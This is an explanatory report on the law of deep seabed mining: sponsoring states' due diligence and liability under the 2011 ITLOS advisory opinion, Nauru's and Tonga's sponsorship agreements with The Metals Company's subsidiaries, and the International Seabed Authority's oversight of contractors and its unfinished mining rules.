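Paragraphs 161 and 162 qualify this equal treatment. Under Principle 15, states must apply precaution "according to their capabilities", so this duty may be stricter for a developed country. The Chamber warned against relying on the broad labels "developed" and "developing", because the duty depends on a state's scientific knowledge and technical capability in the relevant field. A state with no marine scientists might be held to a less strict standard when handling uncertain evidence, but it would still have to pass a law. The duty to follow best environmental practices is not adjusted for capability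 in this way.

Equal duties are harder for Nauru to meet than for Germany, which has many more officials. But the damage to the seabed is the same whichever government was responsible for supervision, and a state that cannot supervise a mining company does not have to sponsor one. To address the unfairness, the Chamber said developing states should receive assistance and training. Whether this is enough depends on whether other governments provide it, which the Chamber had no power to ensure.

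### When does a sponsor have to pay?

The Chamber's discussion of liability begins at paragraph 164. A sponsoring state is liable only for damage caused by its failure to meet its obligations, and the Chamber refused to presume that causal link. If the failure causes no damage, customary international law determines the consequences. Other states could still insist, for example, that the sponsor pass a law it had failed to enact.

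Some participants had argued for strict liability, which would make the sponsor pay even if it was not at fault. The Chamber replied that a duty of diligence rules this out. UNCLOS also exempts a sponsor from liability if its laws and administrative measures are "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance.

A sponsoring state at fault is liable for the actual amount of the damage, without a cap, and remains liable after exploration has ended. The Chamber noted that treaties on nuclear energy and oil pollution combine strict liability with a limit on the amount. Under the seabed rules, a sponsor is liable only if it is at fault, but the amount is unlimited. Nauru therefore did not get a ceiling on its potential losses, but it learned that it could avoid liability for NORI's breaches by legislating and supervising properly. For a small country, that is probably better than being liable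 up to a high cap even when the government has done nothing wrong.

UNCLOS does not specify who may claim compensation. The Chamber suggested that claimants might include the Authority, other seabed miners, other users of the sea and coastal states. It added that any party to UNCLOS might be entitled to claim for environmental damage, because states owe all parties the duty to preserve the environment of the high seas and the Area.

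If two states sponsor a contractor, a claimant can normally recover full damages from either state. But a contractor and its sponsoring state are liable separately, each for its own failure, and the state owes nothing once the contractor has paid for all the damage.

### The liability gap

These rules can leave some damage uncompensated, which is known as the liability gap. A sponsor does not have to cover what its contractor cannot pay if the sponsor was careful, or if its carelessness did not cause the damage. The contractor remains liable, but a claim against a bankrupt company may be worth very little.

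States disagreed about whether the sponsor should have to pay for damage the contractor could not cover. The Chamber decided in paragraph 204 that it should not, because the sponsor would then be paying for damage it was not responsible for. The Chamber also concluded that customary law did not impose this duty, since the International Law Commission's work on harm from lawful acts had not yet produced a rule making states liable for such harm.

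The Chamber suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund to cover the uncompensated damage, but it did not design one or decide who should contribute. If contractors paid into the fund, the industry would cover damage caused by its insolvent members, instead of leaving the loss to victims or the sponsor's taxpayers. The unfinished exploitation rules would be a natural place to create such a fund. A sponsoring state can also make uncompensated damage less likely by requiring a company to show that it has enough money or insurance before agreeing to sponsor it.

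### Why a contract with the company is not enough

The Chamber held in paragraphs 223 to 226 that a sponsoring state cannot meet its obligations just by signing a contract in which the company promises to follow the rules. UNCLOS requires laws, regulations and administrative measures. Other states and pollution victims generally cannot rely on a contract between a government and its contractor. The contract may also be secret, because the Authority requires only the certificate of sponsorship, so outsiders could not check what the state had demanded. A government that depends on the company for income might quietly choose not to enforce it.

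A sponsoring state must keep its national measures in force for as long as the contractor's contract with the Authority lasts, and those measures must cover the duties that remain after exploration ends. But the Authority may sign the contract before the sponsor has passed any law. This is a weakness, because the best time to demand a law is while the company and its sponsor still need the Authority's approval.

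The Chamber declined to write a model statute because it considered policy choices a matter for governments, but it did set some limits. A sponsor must act reasonably and in good faith, make the contractor's obligations enforceable, and have environmental rules at least as strict as the Authority's. The Chamber suggested that a sponsor's laws might also cover a company's finances and technical ability, the conditions for sponsorship, penalties, and "active supervision" of the contractor.

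Governments soon began quoting that phrase. *From the Depths* (French, 2011) reports that Germany did so in July 2011, when the Council approved the applications from NORI and TOML. That month, the Authority's Assembly also welcomed the Chamber's decision to answer the request (International Seabed Authority, 2011). Several sponsoring states later passed statutes in response to the opinion.

### One spill under three governments

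Suppose Corrin is testing its collector when a worn valve bursts and pollutes another contractor's site. Corrin's contract required it to replace the valve, so it has broken the rules and owes compensation for all $50 million of the damage. It can pay only $10 million. Suppose also that states C and D have identical laws and enforce them equally well.

If the sponsors have no mining law, they were in breach of their duties before the valve burst, and they cannot use the exemption. A sponsorship agreement with Corrin would not change that. But the claimant still has to prove that the lack of a law caused the damage. It would argue that any reasonable law would have required equipment inspections, and that an inspector would have noticed the problem with the valve. If that argument succeeds, the sponsors presumably owe the remaining $40 million, and the claimant can recover all of it from either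 state.

Suppose the sponsors have a law that requires an inspection every year, but nobody has ever done one. The sponsors still do not qualify for the exemption, because a state must take administrative measures as well as pass laws. Causation should be easier to prove in this case, because the law specifies which inspection the officials skipped and the claimant does not have to work out what a reasonable law would have required. The sponsors might still avoid liability if the valve wore out only after the inspection was due.

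If the sponsors enforced their law properly, they owe nothing for Corrin's breach. For example, their inspectors may have found the worn valve and ordered Corrin to replace it, and Corrin may then have sent them forged repair records. The claimant receives $10 million from Corrin and cannot recover the other $40 million unless the Authority has created a fund. If a satellite had caused the same loss on the ground in another country, the launching state would owe all of it, however careful its regulator had been.

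The opinion does not settle what happens when one sponsoring state is careless and the other is careful. The general rule that a claimant can recover full compensation from either sponsor suggests that the careful state might have to pay. But a state's exemption from liability depends on its own measures, so the careful state would have a good argument that it owes nothing.

### What critics have said

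Freestone expected some commentators to be disappointed that the Chamber had not made sponsors strictly liable. There is a reasonable case for strict liability, because the sponsor, unlike the victims, can choose whether to back the company and can demand insurance from it. Freestone replies that the wording of UNCLOS weighs heavily against strict liability, and that the Authority could still introduce it through its mining rules. It would be odd for judges to impose a liability that the treaty expressly excludes for careful states. Strict liability without a cap would also have brought about what Nauru originally feared.

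Another objection is that the opinion leaves out shipping the minerals to land and extracting the metals there. It covers raising minerals to the surface, removing the water from them and dumping the waste at sea. Freestone warns that the liability rules so miss some potentially harmful parts of the business. But the Chamber included removing water and dumping waste because these are among the most hazardous activities, and it left out transport to land partly to avoid a conflict with the rules on navigation. A factory on land is also subject to the laws of the country where it stands.

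The quality of a sponsor's supervision also depends on the rules it has to enforce. *Corporate responsibility and deep seabed mining* argues that the Authority's draft Mining Code, its rules on exploring and mining the Area, does not require strict enough due diligence from mining companies, given how uncertain the science is. If that is right, a state could supervise its contractor conscientiously and still allow serious harm. The opinion partly addresses this problem by allowing sponsors to set stricter environmental rules than the Authority's and requiring them to take precautions of their own. However, a government that wants to attract mining companies has little reason to be stricter than required.

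French welcomes sponsorship as a creative way to bring private companies under international law, but cautions against generalizing too much from such an unusual regime. Few other activities have an international body that awards contracts and protects common property. Courts have nevertheless applied parts of the Chamber's reasoning well beyond the seabed.

### How later courts used the opinion

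In a 2015 opinion on illegal fishing off West Africa, the full Tribunal applied the Chamber's explanation of "responsibility to ensure" to flag states, the countries where fishing vessels are registered. It also extended due diligence to international organizations that sign fishing agreements with coastal states. If such an organization is not diligent, the coastal states can hold it liable when a member's vessel breaks their fishing laws, according to an ITLOS press release (2015).

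The Tribunal returned to due diligence in May 2024, when it answered a request from a commission of small island states about climate change. ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31* (2024) records that the opinion was unanimous. Dimitrakos (2025), in *The ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, explains that the Tribunal considered whether states' duties to protect the sea were due diligence obligations of conduct, the category the Chamber had used in 2011. The law firm Fietta's summary, *ITLOS delivers unanimous advisory opinion on obligations of UNCLOS Parties*, reports that states must also ensure that private actors under their jurisdiction or control comply.

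The Tribunal's 2024 opinion covered what states must do but not the consequences of a breach, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *“Stringent Due Diligence”, Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States*. It did not take up the Chamber's work on liability, so the liability gap the Chamber had left remained.

The most important endorsement came from the International Court of Justice in July 2025, in its climate opinion. In paragraph 294 of the text published by the United Nations, the Court quoted the Chamber's passage on precaution and agreed that a state is not diligent if it disregards plausible signs of risk. The Chamber was interpreting the duties of seabed sponsors, but the Court used the passage to describe the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm, which also applies to countries outside UNCLOS, such as the United States.

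The Court also held that a state may be responsible if it lacks the laws needed to limit emissions by private actors, such as companies, according to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*.

The Court's treatment of rich and poor states had quite a different emphasis from the Chamber's. The Court called a state's capabilities "a key factor" in deciding how much diligence it owes. A state without the resources to obtain scientific information and act on it may not be at fault for failing to take preventive measures. The 2024 opinion had also set a higher standard for states with greater resources.

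A poor sponsor could cite both climate opinions to argue that it should owe less than a rich one. The argument would probably be weaker for seabed mining, because every country produces emissions but none has to sponsor a mining company. The Court also warned that limited means do not give a state a general exemption from due diligence. A sponsor with few officials might therefore be allowed less sophisticated monitoring, but it would still need a law and someone to enforce it.

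## What laws have sponsoring states passed, and are they enforced?

Nauru's law gives its regulator most of the powers a careful sponsor would need, but Nauru has signed a contract with its seabed miner that makes several of those powers harder to use. Under the same contract, Nauru would receive millions of dollars if a sister company of the miner starts mining under an American licence. It is less clear how well sponsoring states as a whole enforce their laws, because the Authority's records cover the laws that states have submitted but not their enforcement.

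### What the Authority's list shows

The Council of the International Seabed Authority asked for a report on national seabed mining laws in 2011 and has since made it an annual item. In 2017 the Assembly invited sponsoring states to review their laws in light of the 2011 opinion. The latest report, *Laws, regulations and administrative measures adopted by sponsoring States and other members* (2026), lists 44 states that had supplied the texts of their laws, or information about them, by 8 May 2026, including Nauru, Tonga, the United Kingdom, Singapore, China and Germany.

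The report counts sponsoring states and other countries together, including the United States, which cannot sponsor anyone. Some states may also have sent information without having passed a statute. The figure of 44 is therefore not a count of sponsoring states with mining laws.

A state missing from the list may still have a law that it never sent to the Authority. Bahrain is not on the list, although the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that it is sponsoring an application by the company Impossible Metals for an exploration contract. Mauritius is also missing, but it told the Authority that its lawyers were reviewing two bills, one for its own waters and one for activities in the Area.

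On 22 April 2026, the Authority asked members for new texts and updates, and five had replied by 8 May. This was a poor response, though states had only 16 days and those whose laws had not changed had little to send. More seriously, the list does not show which sponsors have no law and are therefore already in breach of their duties.

### Nauru's powers under its own law

Nauru's worries about liability led to the 2011 opinion. Its *Nauru Seabed Minerals Authority Act 2024* set up a regulator with a three-member board and a chief executive whom the minister appoints with the Cabinet's approval.

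A sponsoring state usually also signs a contract with the company, called a sponsorship agreement, that covers payments, inspections and how either side can end the arrangement. Nauru signed a revised agreement with NORI on 29 May 2025, replacing one from 2017. NORI's parent, The Metals Company (TMC), is a Canadian company listed on an American stock exchange, so it had to disclose the deal to investors. TMC's *Form 8-K* (2025) includes the agreement, with some figures blacked out.

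The table compares the Act with the agreement.

| What the sponsor needs to do | Nauru's 2024 Act | NORI's 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse sponsorship** | The Cabinet decides, on the regulator's advice, using tests that include the company's finances, skills and record, and the national interest | Nauru will sponsor NORI's application to mine if NORI meets the Act's qualification criteria |
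| **Withdraw sponsorship** | The regulator can start revocation after a material breach | Nauru cannot end the agreement if NORI compensates it for the breach; a disputed termination waits for arbitration |
| **Demand information** | From anyone; refusal can bring a $200,000 fine, 10 years in prison, or both | NORI reports every year; Nauru can request one audit of production a year |
| **Inspect** | Observers on ships, checks of records, real-time monitoring | Similar access, but NORI can turn away an inspector it considers unsuitable or unsafe |
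| **Penalize** | Up to $2 million, on top of any compensation | Suspension in an emergency, or for "serious persistent and wilful violations" after a warning |
| **Require financial security** | Insurance, a possible deposit, and an indemnity for the state | TMC guarantees some of NORI's debts to Nauru and gives a limited indemnity |
| **Let victims sue** | The company is liable for the actual damage; the Act covers the Supreme Court's jurisdiction and registration of the Chamber's decisions | Covers disputes between Nauru and NORI, which go to arbitration in Singapore |

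As written, the Act does most of what the Chamber asked for. Its duties are legally binding on the company, and the regulator can also inspect the company's affiliates and subcontractors. The regulator must publish sponsorship agreements on its website, except for confidential details. This partly addresses the Chamber's concern about secret contracts.

The $2 million limit on penalties is low for an industry that needs so much investment. Revocation is a much stronger threat, because a contractor must have a sponsor.

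The Act also gives the regulator two jobs that conflict. It has to control sponsored companies, but it also has to guide applicants, help them deal with the Authority in Kingston and help negotiate their payments to Nauru. One of the Act's objectives is to secure "optimum financial and other benefits" for the country. A government with few officials may have to combine these jobs, but the same people then have to promote a company and decide whether to punish it.

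Under another section, Nauru must not impose unnecessary or duplicate burdens on the companies it sponsors. Any requirement it adds must be consistent with UNCLOS, the Authority's rules and other international standards. A stricter rule can still be consistent with the Authority's, but a company that wanted to resist it would probably cite this section.

### How the contract limits the regulator

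Some of the agreement's terms are ordinary, reasonable protections for an investor, such as confidentiality for NORI's data and safety training for inspectors who board its ships. The terms on suspending and ending the arrangement are more worrying.

Suppose state C had given the same terms to Corrin Minerals, the invented contractor, and state C's inspectors found the worn valve before it burst. Corrin refuses to replace the valve, and state C orders it to suspend the test. If Corrin disputes the reasons, the suspension is delayed or lifted until the dispute procedure ends. The dispute can ultimately go to three arbitrators in Singapore, and the clause does not clearly exempt emergencies. State C could ask a court for an urgent order in the meantime.

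State C could also use its statute. Nauru's Act lets the regulator order a company to take corrective action or refrain from an activity, and under the agreement, the Act as it stood at signing prevails over any conflicting term. A well-advised government would therefore rely on the Act rather than the agreement's suspension clause. If state C waited for the arbitrators and the valve burst, the victim would have a good argument that the state had lost its exemption from liability.

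The termination rules are also odd for a seabed sponsor. Nauru can end the agreement over a material breach only if the breach causes it demonstrable material damage. NORI's site is far from Nauru, and pollution there would mostly harm an environment that Nauru does not own, so a serious breach could leave Nauru without a contractual right to terminate. The Act has a separate procedure for revoking sponsorship, but Nauru has promised to withdraw only in accordance with both the agreement and the Act.

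The agreement could also make it expensive for Nauru to tighten its rules. Nauru may not pass laws that reduce NORI's rights unless it needs them to meet its international obligations as a sponsor. Even then, if such a law materially raises NORI's financial obligations, the two sides must negotiate changes to Nauru's payments that keep NORI's financial burden the same.

### Payments for mining under another state's licence

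If NORI mines under a contract with the Authority, it will pay Nauru a fixed amount for each tonne of nodules, adjusted for American inflation. TMC blacked out the amount.

The 2025 agreement added a "continuity benefit", which Nauru receives if another TMC subsidiary obtains an American permit for seabed mining and starts commercial production under it. NORI would then pay Nauru $1 million in the first year, $2 million in the second, $4 million in the third, $8 million in the fourth and $10 million in the fifth. The total over the life of the arrangement is supposed to be between $265 million and $515 million, depending on TMC's stock market value. The first five payments come to only $25 million, so at least $240 million of this would come from later payments that the parties have yet to negotiate.

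Nauru also received a warrant, which gives it the right to buy about 9.1 million TMC shares at $4.72 each until May 2030. It can use the warrant only if the American-licensed mining begins. If the shares were worth $10 by then, Nauru would gain about $48 million. It would first have to raise the $43 million needed to buy them all, which is more than its GDP around the time of the 2011 opinion, or transfer the warrant to someone who could.

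The conditions for stopping the payments affect Nauru's incentives as a sponsor:

- NORI can stop paying if the American-licensed mining stops.
- NORI also stops paying if Nauru withdraws its sponsorship without NORI's consent.
- Once that mining has begun, the payments continue even if NORI gives up its contract with the Authority or the Authority terminates it.

Nauru would therefore lose the money by disciplining NORI in the strongest way available to it, but not if the Authority did so.

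Nauru also promised not to oppose or obstruct the sister company's American application, or any mining under it, in any international or domestic forum. It may still speak up to defend its own rights or reputation. Two other clauses protect its legal position by providing that Nauru sponsors only NORI and takes no responsibility for the rest of the group, and that the new payment terms do not require it to recognize rights over minerals from the Area except in accordance with UNCLOS.

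Tonga signed a similar agreement with TOML on 4 August 2025, replacing one from 2021. According to a second filing, The Metals Company's *Form 8-K* (2025), Tonga made the same promise not to oppose an American licence and has the same protection against having to recognize one. But unlike Nauru's, Tonga's continuity payments begin only if the American-licensed mining takes place in TOML's contract area, so Tonga could get nothing if TMC mined only elsewhere.

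Tonga's terms also look weaker. TOML only has to "endeavour" to pay the agreed minimum total, while NORI must ensure that it is paid. Tonga's warrant lets it buy one million shares at $5.87 each. TMC blacked out the payment amounts, so Tongans cannot judge from the published text whether the money is worth the risk.

### The critics and the governments

Greenpeace (2026) argues that both agreements set up payments that depend on unlawful mining in the Area, and that they show NORI and TOML expected such mining and were prepared to accommodate it. Duncan Currie, a lawyer with the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, told RNZ (2025) that the company had in effect given Nauru an incentive to break international law. In Tonga, critics have also objected to the legal risks and lack of transparency. Samoa News' *Tonga signs with mining company* reports that the government signed the original 2021 agreement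 with little public consultation.

The governments present the new terms as protection for benefits they already expected. Nauru keeps its existing payments, training and community programmes, and will also receive continuity benefits whether NORI or another TMC subsidiary starts commercial production, according to the Government of Nauru's *TMC and Nauru announce updated sponsorship agreement for Nauru Ocean Resources Inc*, a joint announcement with TMC. Scoop's *Nauru, Metals Company revise deep sea mining agreement* reports that President David Adeang called TMC a "trusted and respectful" partner and said the arrangement could be a model for other developing countries.

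Matangi Tonga's *Tonga renews sponsorship agreement with Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd* (2025) reports that Tonga's lands minister, 'Uhilamoelangi Fasi, also supported his country's agreement. The joint announcement in Ocean Mining Intel's *TMC and Tonga Announce Updated Sponsorship Agreement for Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd* says that Tonga remains committed to sponsoring TOML.

The governments can make a better argument from the agreements. Nauru and NORI expect delays in the Authority's exploitation rules to prevent NORI from mining. The later payments are meant to be no higher than what Nauru would reasonably have received if NORI had mined under a contract with the Authority. On this view, the continuity benefit replaces income that Nauru would otherwise lose because of a dispute it cannot control.

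A poor country can reasonably want that protection, but the critics are right about the incentive, whether or not American-licensed mining is lawful. A sponsor should be ready to act against its contractor. If the Authority asked Nauru to investigate whether NORI had improperly helped its sister company, Nauru could lose hundreds of millions of dollars by investigating thoroughly. The clause that preserves Nauru's legal position under UNCLOS does not remove this conflict of interest. The governments could have reduced it by requiring the payments to continue after a justified withdrawal of sponsorship.

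### Who pays for supervision?

NORI pays Nauru an annual administration fee to cover the cost of sponsorship, including the regulator's monitoring of NORI and Nauru's dealings with the Authority. The fee is at most $500,000 in the first year and can rise by no more than 5% a year. The regulator must show NORI a budget before each payment and account for how it spent the previous payment.

Charging the company is sensible, because Nauru's taxpayers should not have to subsidize a private miner. Half a million dollars may be enough to supervise one company that is only exploring, especially since NORI has to house inspectors on its ships. But commercial mining would need closer supervision, and the agreement does not provide for a larger increase when mining starts. Tonga's agreement is better on this point, because it requires a review of the fee once TOML has an exploitation contract, so that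 the fee can cover extra costs such as inspectors. However, Tonga may also spend the fee on supporting TOML at the Authority.

It is also unclear whether NORI would keep paying the fee once continuity benefits began. Under one clause, the benefits replace nearly all other charges, but another clause treats the fee as separate. The benefits go into a fund for future generations, so they would not automatically pay for inspectors.

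The regulator's independence is another concern. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sai Sasikumar, was part of a delegation that presented the revised agreement at a TMC briefing in New York, according to the Government of Nauru's *Nauru leaders meet top US officials in White House* (2025). Her participation will make it harder for the regulator to convince outsiders that it is impartial, though it does not show that she supervises NORI leniently.

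### How could outsiders check enforcement?

The Authority's report on national laws does not cover inspections, staff numbers or penalties, so it can list a state that has never sent an inspector to sea.

Nauru's rules should produce some of this evidence. The Act requires the regulator to publish non-confidential details of its warnings, orders and fines in the government gazette. NORI must file a compliance statement every year, and the Government of Nauru's *Nauru Seabed Minerals Authority Regulations 2025* (2025) set out a form for it. These statements are useful only if someone checks them against what inspectors find on board.

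The number of fines is a poor measure of enforcement while contractors are still exploring. The chair of the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission reported in July 2026 that most contractors were carrying out their plans satisfactorily. Many were also spending much less than they had projected. A sponsor might have issued no penalties because its contractor had done little wrong, or because nobody had checked. Figures on inspections, and on what officials did about the problems they found, would help show which was the case.

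In July 2026, the Council asked for some of that information, urging the relevant sponsoring states to report their contractors' non-compliance under exploration contracts and the measures they had taken to make the contractors comply. It also asked the Secretary-General to keep using the annual report to name contractors whose performance needs further attention.

The request sets no penalty for a state that ignores it, but sponsors already have a direct obligation to assist the Authority, so a refusal would be hard to justify. Naming the contractors also shows other governments which sponsors have something to explain, making it easier to notice if they don't respond. At the same meeting, Belgium called for the Authority to look into every legal means of enforcing its rules, and the African Group wanted the Authority to work with contractors before problems became breaches.

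## How does the International Seabed Authority control contractors, and why are its mining rules unfinished?

The International Seabed Authority has its own contract with everyone who explores the Area, so it can demand reports and corrections from a company without going through the sponsoring state. Satellite operators have no such second supervisor. So far the Authority has signed contracts only for exploration. Its members have been negotiating rules for commercial mining for more than a decade, and many of them now think mining should not start until scientists know more about the deep sea.

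### Who runs the Authority

Every member has a seat in the Assembly, which sets the budget and must approve any mining rules that the Council adopts. The Council's 36 seats go to five groups: large consumers of the minerals, the biggest investors in seabed mining, major exporters of the same minerals, developing states with special interests, and states chosen for regional balance. A country that depends on its own copper or nickel mines can therefore help write the rules for seabed miners that would compete with them.

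The Legal and Technical Commission, whose members are experts in fields such as mining, oceanography and law, does most of the technical work. A secretariat deals with contractors from day to day. UNCLOS also provides for the Enterprise, a body through which the Authority would itself mine on behalf of humankind. The Enterprise has only an interim director-general and is not yet operating.

### A contract from application to expiry

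At the end of January 2026, 21 contractors held 31 exploration contracts with the Authority, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026). Nineteen were for nodules, eight for sulphides, which form around hot vents, and four for cobalt-rich crusts, which build up on undersea mountains. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) gave the same totals in July. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin mentions 21 contracts, but that is probably the number of contractors. Governments hold nine of the contracts directly and need no sponsor. China sponsors five, more than any other state.

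Corrin Minerals, the invented contractor, submits a plan of work with its sponsors' certificates. The plan covers its activities for the first five years, its expected spending in each year and a training programme. The Commission can ask questions about the plan before making a recommendation to the Council. In early 2026 it questioned Impossible Metals' Bahraini company about its plan, and the company answered in May. In June the company reported material changes to its application, including a transfer of shares, and said it would need some months to resolve them. The Commission postponed the application until 2027.

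Corrin's contract lasts 15 years. It sends annual reports, and every five years it reviews its progress with the Secretary-General and agrees a new programme. Before it tests a collector on the seabed, it sends the Authority an environmental impact statement. This step can take a long time. Germany's geological institute submitted a statement in December 2024 and, after its collector fell behind schedule, an updated one in February 2026. The Commission still had questions in July.

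Corrin must also hand back parts of its site on a fixed schedule, so it cannot keep a large area when it wants only the best part. In a May update to *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026), the Authority reported that the German institute had given up 75% of its sulphide area. South Korea had returned a third of its crust area and must return another third by March 2028.

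A contractor that is not ready to mine after 15 years can ask for a five-year extension. The Commission must recommend approval if the contractor has tried in good faith to carry out its contract and either reasons beyond its control kept it from finishing its preparations or economic conditions do not yet justify mining. The Council extended all nine contracts that were due to expire in 2026. Six of these date from 2001 and had already been extended twice, so their holders will have had 30 years to explore by 2031.

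All the applicants cited the lack of exploitation rules as a reason. The Authority's delay therefore makes the test easy for contractors to pass, and the Commission has told the Council to treat this as a policy problem. The Commission also keeps extensions separate from its procedures for poor performance and other breaches, so the Council was able to extend NORI's contract during an inquiry into the company. Mexico defended the separation as good for legal certainty. Costa Rica and Chile thought a contractor's record should count, and good faith seems hard to judge without looking at that record.

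### What the Commission found in 2026

In July 2026, the International Seabed Authority's Legal and Technical Commission concluded from 30 annual reports on work done in 2025 that most contractors were following their plans but many were underspending. The Authority's *Report of the Chair of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2026) describes a general slowdown in exploration, which many contractors blamed on the unfinished mining rules. For most of the contractors that underspent, the Commission did not treat the low spending as a failure to perform.

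However, a contractor can follow its plan and still fail to collect the evidence needed for a decision on mining. Some contractors withheld data because they considered it confidential or wanted to publish it first, and the Commission reminded them that they had to submit it. Many environmental studies did not explain how they would help establish a baseline, the record of conditions before mining that is needed to measure its effects. Contractors also did little work on animals living in the water above the seabed. Many had not reported enough about their mining technology, even though some were near the end of their contracts or already on extensions.

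If a contractor doesn't meet its obligations, the Commission follows a procedure that takes a year. Suppose the Commission finds a problem in Corrin's annual report in July. It sends Corrin questions, reviews the answers the following March and asks again if it is not satisfied. If Corrin still hasn't explained or fixed the problem by that July, the Commission can name Corrin to the Council.

In July 2025 the Commission named three contractors over four contracts: one held by the Cook Islands Investment Corporation, two by UK Seabed Resources, and one by Marawa, which Kiribati sponsors. A year later the first two had made adjustments. Marawa had asked to suspend its obligations until it found a partner, and was still looking for one.

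The Commission had also flagged nine contractors for questioning in the next cycle. It was eventually satisfied with eight and could not review the ninth because of a pending court case, so it named no new contractors in 2026.

It is unclear how much the naming achieved. The Cook Islands company wrote to complain about it, which suggests that contractors dislike the publicity, but it had proposed a revised programme a month earlier. UK Seabed Resources got a new owner after its parent company, Loke Marine Minerals, went bankrupt, and this probably did more to advance its work than the Authority's criticism.

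The Authority can also suspend or terminate a contract, which is a far more serious threat to a company whose main asset is its claim to a site. In July 2026, Greenpeace and the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition urged it to do so if necessary. Neither of the Authority's 2026 status reports records a suspension, a termination or a fine. Officials might hesitate to end Marawa's contract, for example, because Kiribati would lose a site in an area reserved for developing countries.

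### What the mining rules have to settle

Exploration disturbs fairly small areas, and contractors do not sell what they collect. Commercial mining would do much more damage and earn money, so its rules have to cover questions that the exploration contracts could largely leave open.

| Issue | What states have to decide | Position after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Liability** | When a contractor pays, for what damage and to whom | Many want to treat it as one package; two delegations offered to lead a working group |
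| **Parent companies** | What liability a parent accepts for its subsidiary | Unresolved |
| **Effective control** | How to tell who really runs a contractor | Support for looking at the facts of each case; a draft standard under discussion |
| **Inspection** | What inspectors may enter, order and stop | No agreement on who can issue emergency orders |
| **Environmental thresholds** | How much toxicity, sediment, noise and light to allow | Commission to make recommendations in 2027 |
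| **Payments** | What miners pay, and when the rates can change | No agreement on whether a new payment system would apply to existing contracts |
| **Benefit-sharing** | Who receives the Authority's income | A common heritage fund and other options under study |

The 2011 opinion left a gap when a contractor cannot pay and its sponsors were careful, which the liability rules could close. A promise from the contractor's parent company would help, but parent companies can also go bankrupt, as Loke did. Insurance and a compensation fund would be more dependable. The Commission says a standard on insurance should be a priority, but nobody has drafted one. A standard for the compensation fund is waiting for guidance from the Council.

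If an inspector found Corrin's worn valve during commercial mining, someone would need the power to stop work that day. One delegation insisted that only the Council can issue or suspend emergency orders, but the Council normally meets twice a year. Others suggested giving the power to the Secretary-General or to a small rotating group of Council members. A further option is to let a new compliance committee take temporary measures until the Council can act. This last option seems best if the rules clearly list the measures allowed, since it would deal with the danger and still leave the final decision to the Council.

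States also disagree about how far to trust contractors' own data. Germany proposed that independent experts monitor at least the early phase of mining, and that instruments send their readings straight to the Authority where possible. Opponents questioned what this would add, and some delegations said it would be technically difficult to send data in real time from the deep sea. Some contractors already withhold exploration data, which is a good reason to support Germany's proposal.

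The environmental thresholds are hard to set because there is little scientific evidence to base them on. An expert group has finished a report on toxicity, sediment, noise and light, which the Authority planned to open for 90 days of comments from August 2026. Brazil warned that there is too little evidence to set some of the limits. Ireland wanted further thresholds for biodiversity and habitat loss, which would probably be even harder to quantify.

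Testing could supply some of the missing evidence. Under the current proposals, a contractor would test its equipment on a small scale before applying for a mining contract, then run a pilot operation before commercial production. One delegation thought two tests would cost too much. But a small test cannot show the cumulative effects of a full mining system, and a company that went straight to full production would discover them too late.

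The argument over money also involves countries that mine the same metals on land, because seabed mining could lower their income. The conservation group Oceans North cited a model in which land-based producers lose $1.9 billion in a peak year, far more than the Authority would earn that year. If the model is roughly right, the Authority's income could not cover those losses, let alone leave anything to share. UNCLOS provides for an Economic Planning Commission to work on this problem, but in July 2026 the Council again failed to agree on how to elect the commission's members.

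### Why the negotiations have taken so long

The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, says UNCLOS requires consensus on these questions. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) reports that Chile also asked the Council to keep to the understanding that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. Together these conditions let a few determined governments hold up the whole text over one issue, and give governments little reason to make concessions early.

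States have also moved many details into separate standards and guidelines, which made the main text easier to negotiate but left more documents to draft. The Commission's July list of these documents has 46 entries, some overlapping, and only ten have full drafts. For many of the others, the Commission wants direction from the Council first. The Council asked the Commission to keep drafting and to identify the questions that need direction.

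Earlier deadlines have had little effect. The Authority missed one that Nauru triggered under a two-year rule. In 2023 the Council agreed on a road map that pointed to adoption in 2025, according to TRENDS MENA. When the Council finished its second reading in July 2025, the text was still "heavily bracketed", according to IISD's *ISA Council to engage in intersessional work on deep sea mining code*. Brackets mark wording that states have not agreed on. In 2026 the Council was still debating whether the rules should cover all seabed minerals or only nodules.

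A shortage of money is part of the problem, but probably a smaller part than the number of members in arrears suggests. In July 2026, 49 of the Authority's 172 members were at least two years behind on their contributions, and six had never paid anything. But the Authority had received 93% of the contributions for its 2025–2026 budget, so most of the 49 probably owe small amounts. The Council approved a process for suspending the votes of members in arrears and sent it to the Assembly.

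The Secretary-General's revised budget proposal for 2027 and 2028 is about $30.7 million, or roughly $15 million a year for all of the Authority's work, including supervising every contractor and running the negotiations. Norway and France objected to the size of the increase. The Finance Committee was also concerned that the Authority had left a significant amount of its 2025 programme money unspent, so a larger budget might not speed up the work.

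The Commission is also short of time. Only 30 of its 41 members took part in the July meeting. In March it ran out of time for two of its eight extension applications. It has also postponed a review of the environmental plan for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone until 2027. This part of the Pacific, between Hawaii and Mexico, is where 17 of the 19 nodule contracts lie. If the Commission struggles to supervise exploration, it would need many more people to supervise mining.

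Some of the unfinished rules already affect exploration. In March 2026 a contractor told the Authority that it planned to transfer its contract to someone else. UNCLOS allows this, but the Authority has no agreed procedure for assessing the proposed new holder. The Commission drafted one in 2022, but the Council deferred it until members had decided how transfers and effective control would work under mining contracts. The Commission has now asked whether it may use the draft provisionally.

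### Rules soon, or a pause?

By the end of July 2026, 46 countries supported a moratorium or a "precautionary pause" on commercial mining. They include France, Germany and the United Kingdom, each of which sponsors two exploration contracts. Sponsoring exploration can be consistent with supporting a pause, because exploration can continue in the meantime and might supply the knowledge that these governments say is missing. Palau's president, Surangel Whipps, argued that the damage could be irreversible and that the world has alternatives to seabed metals.

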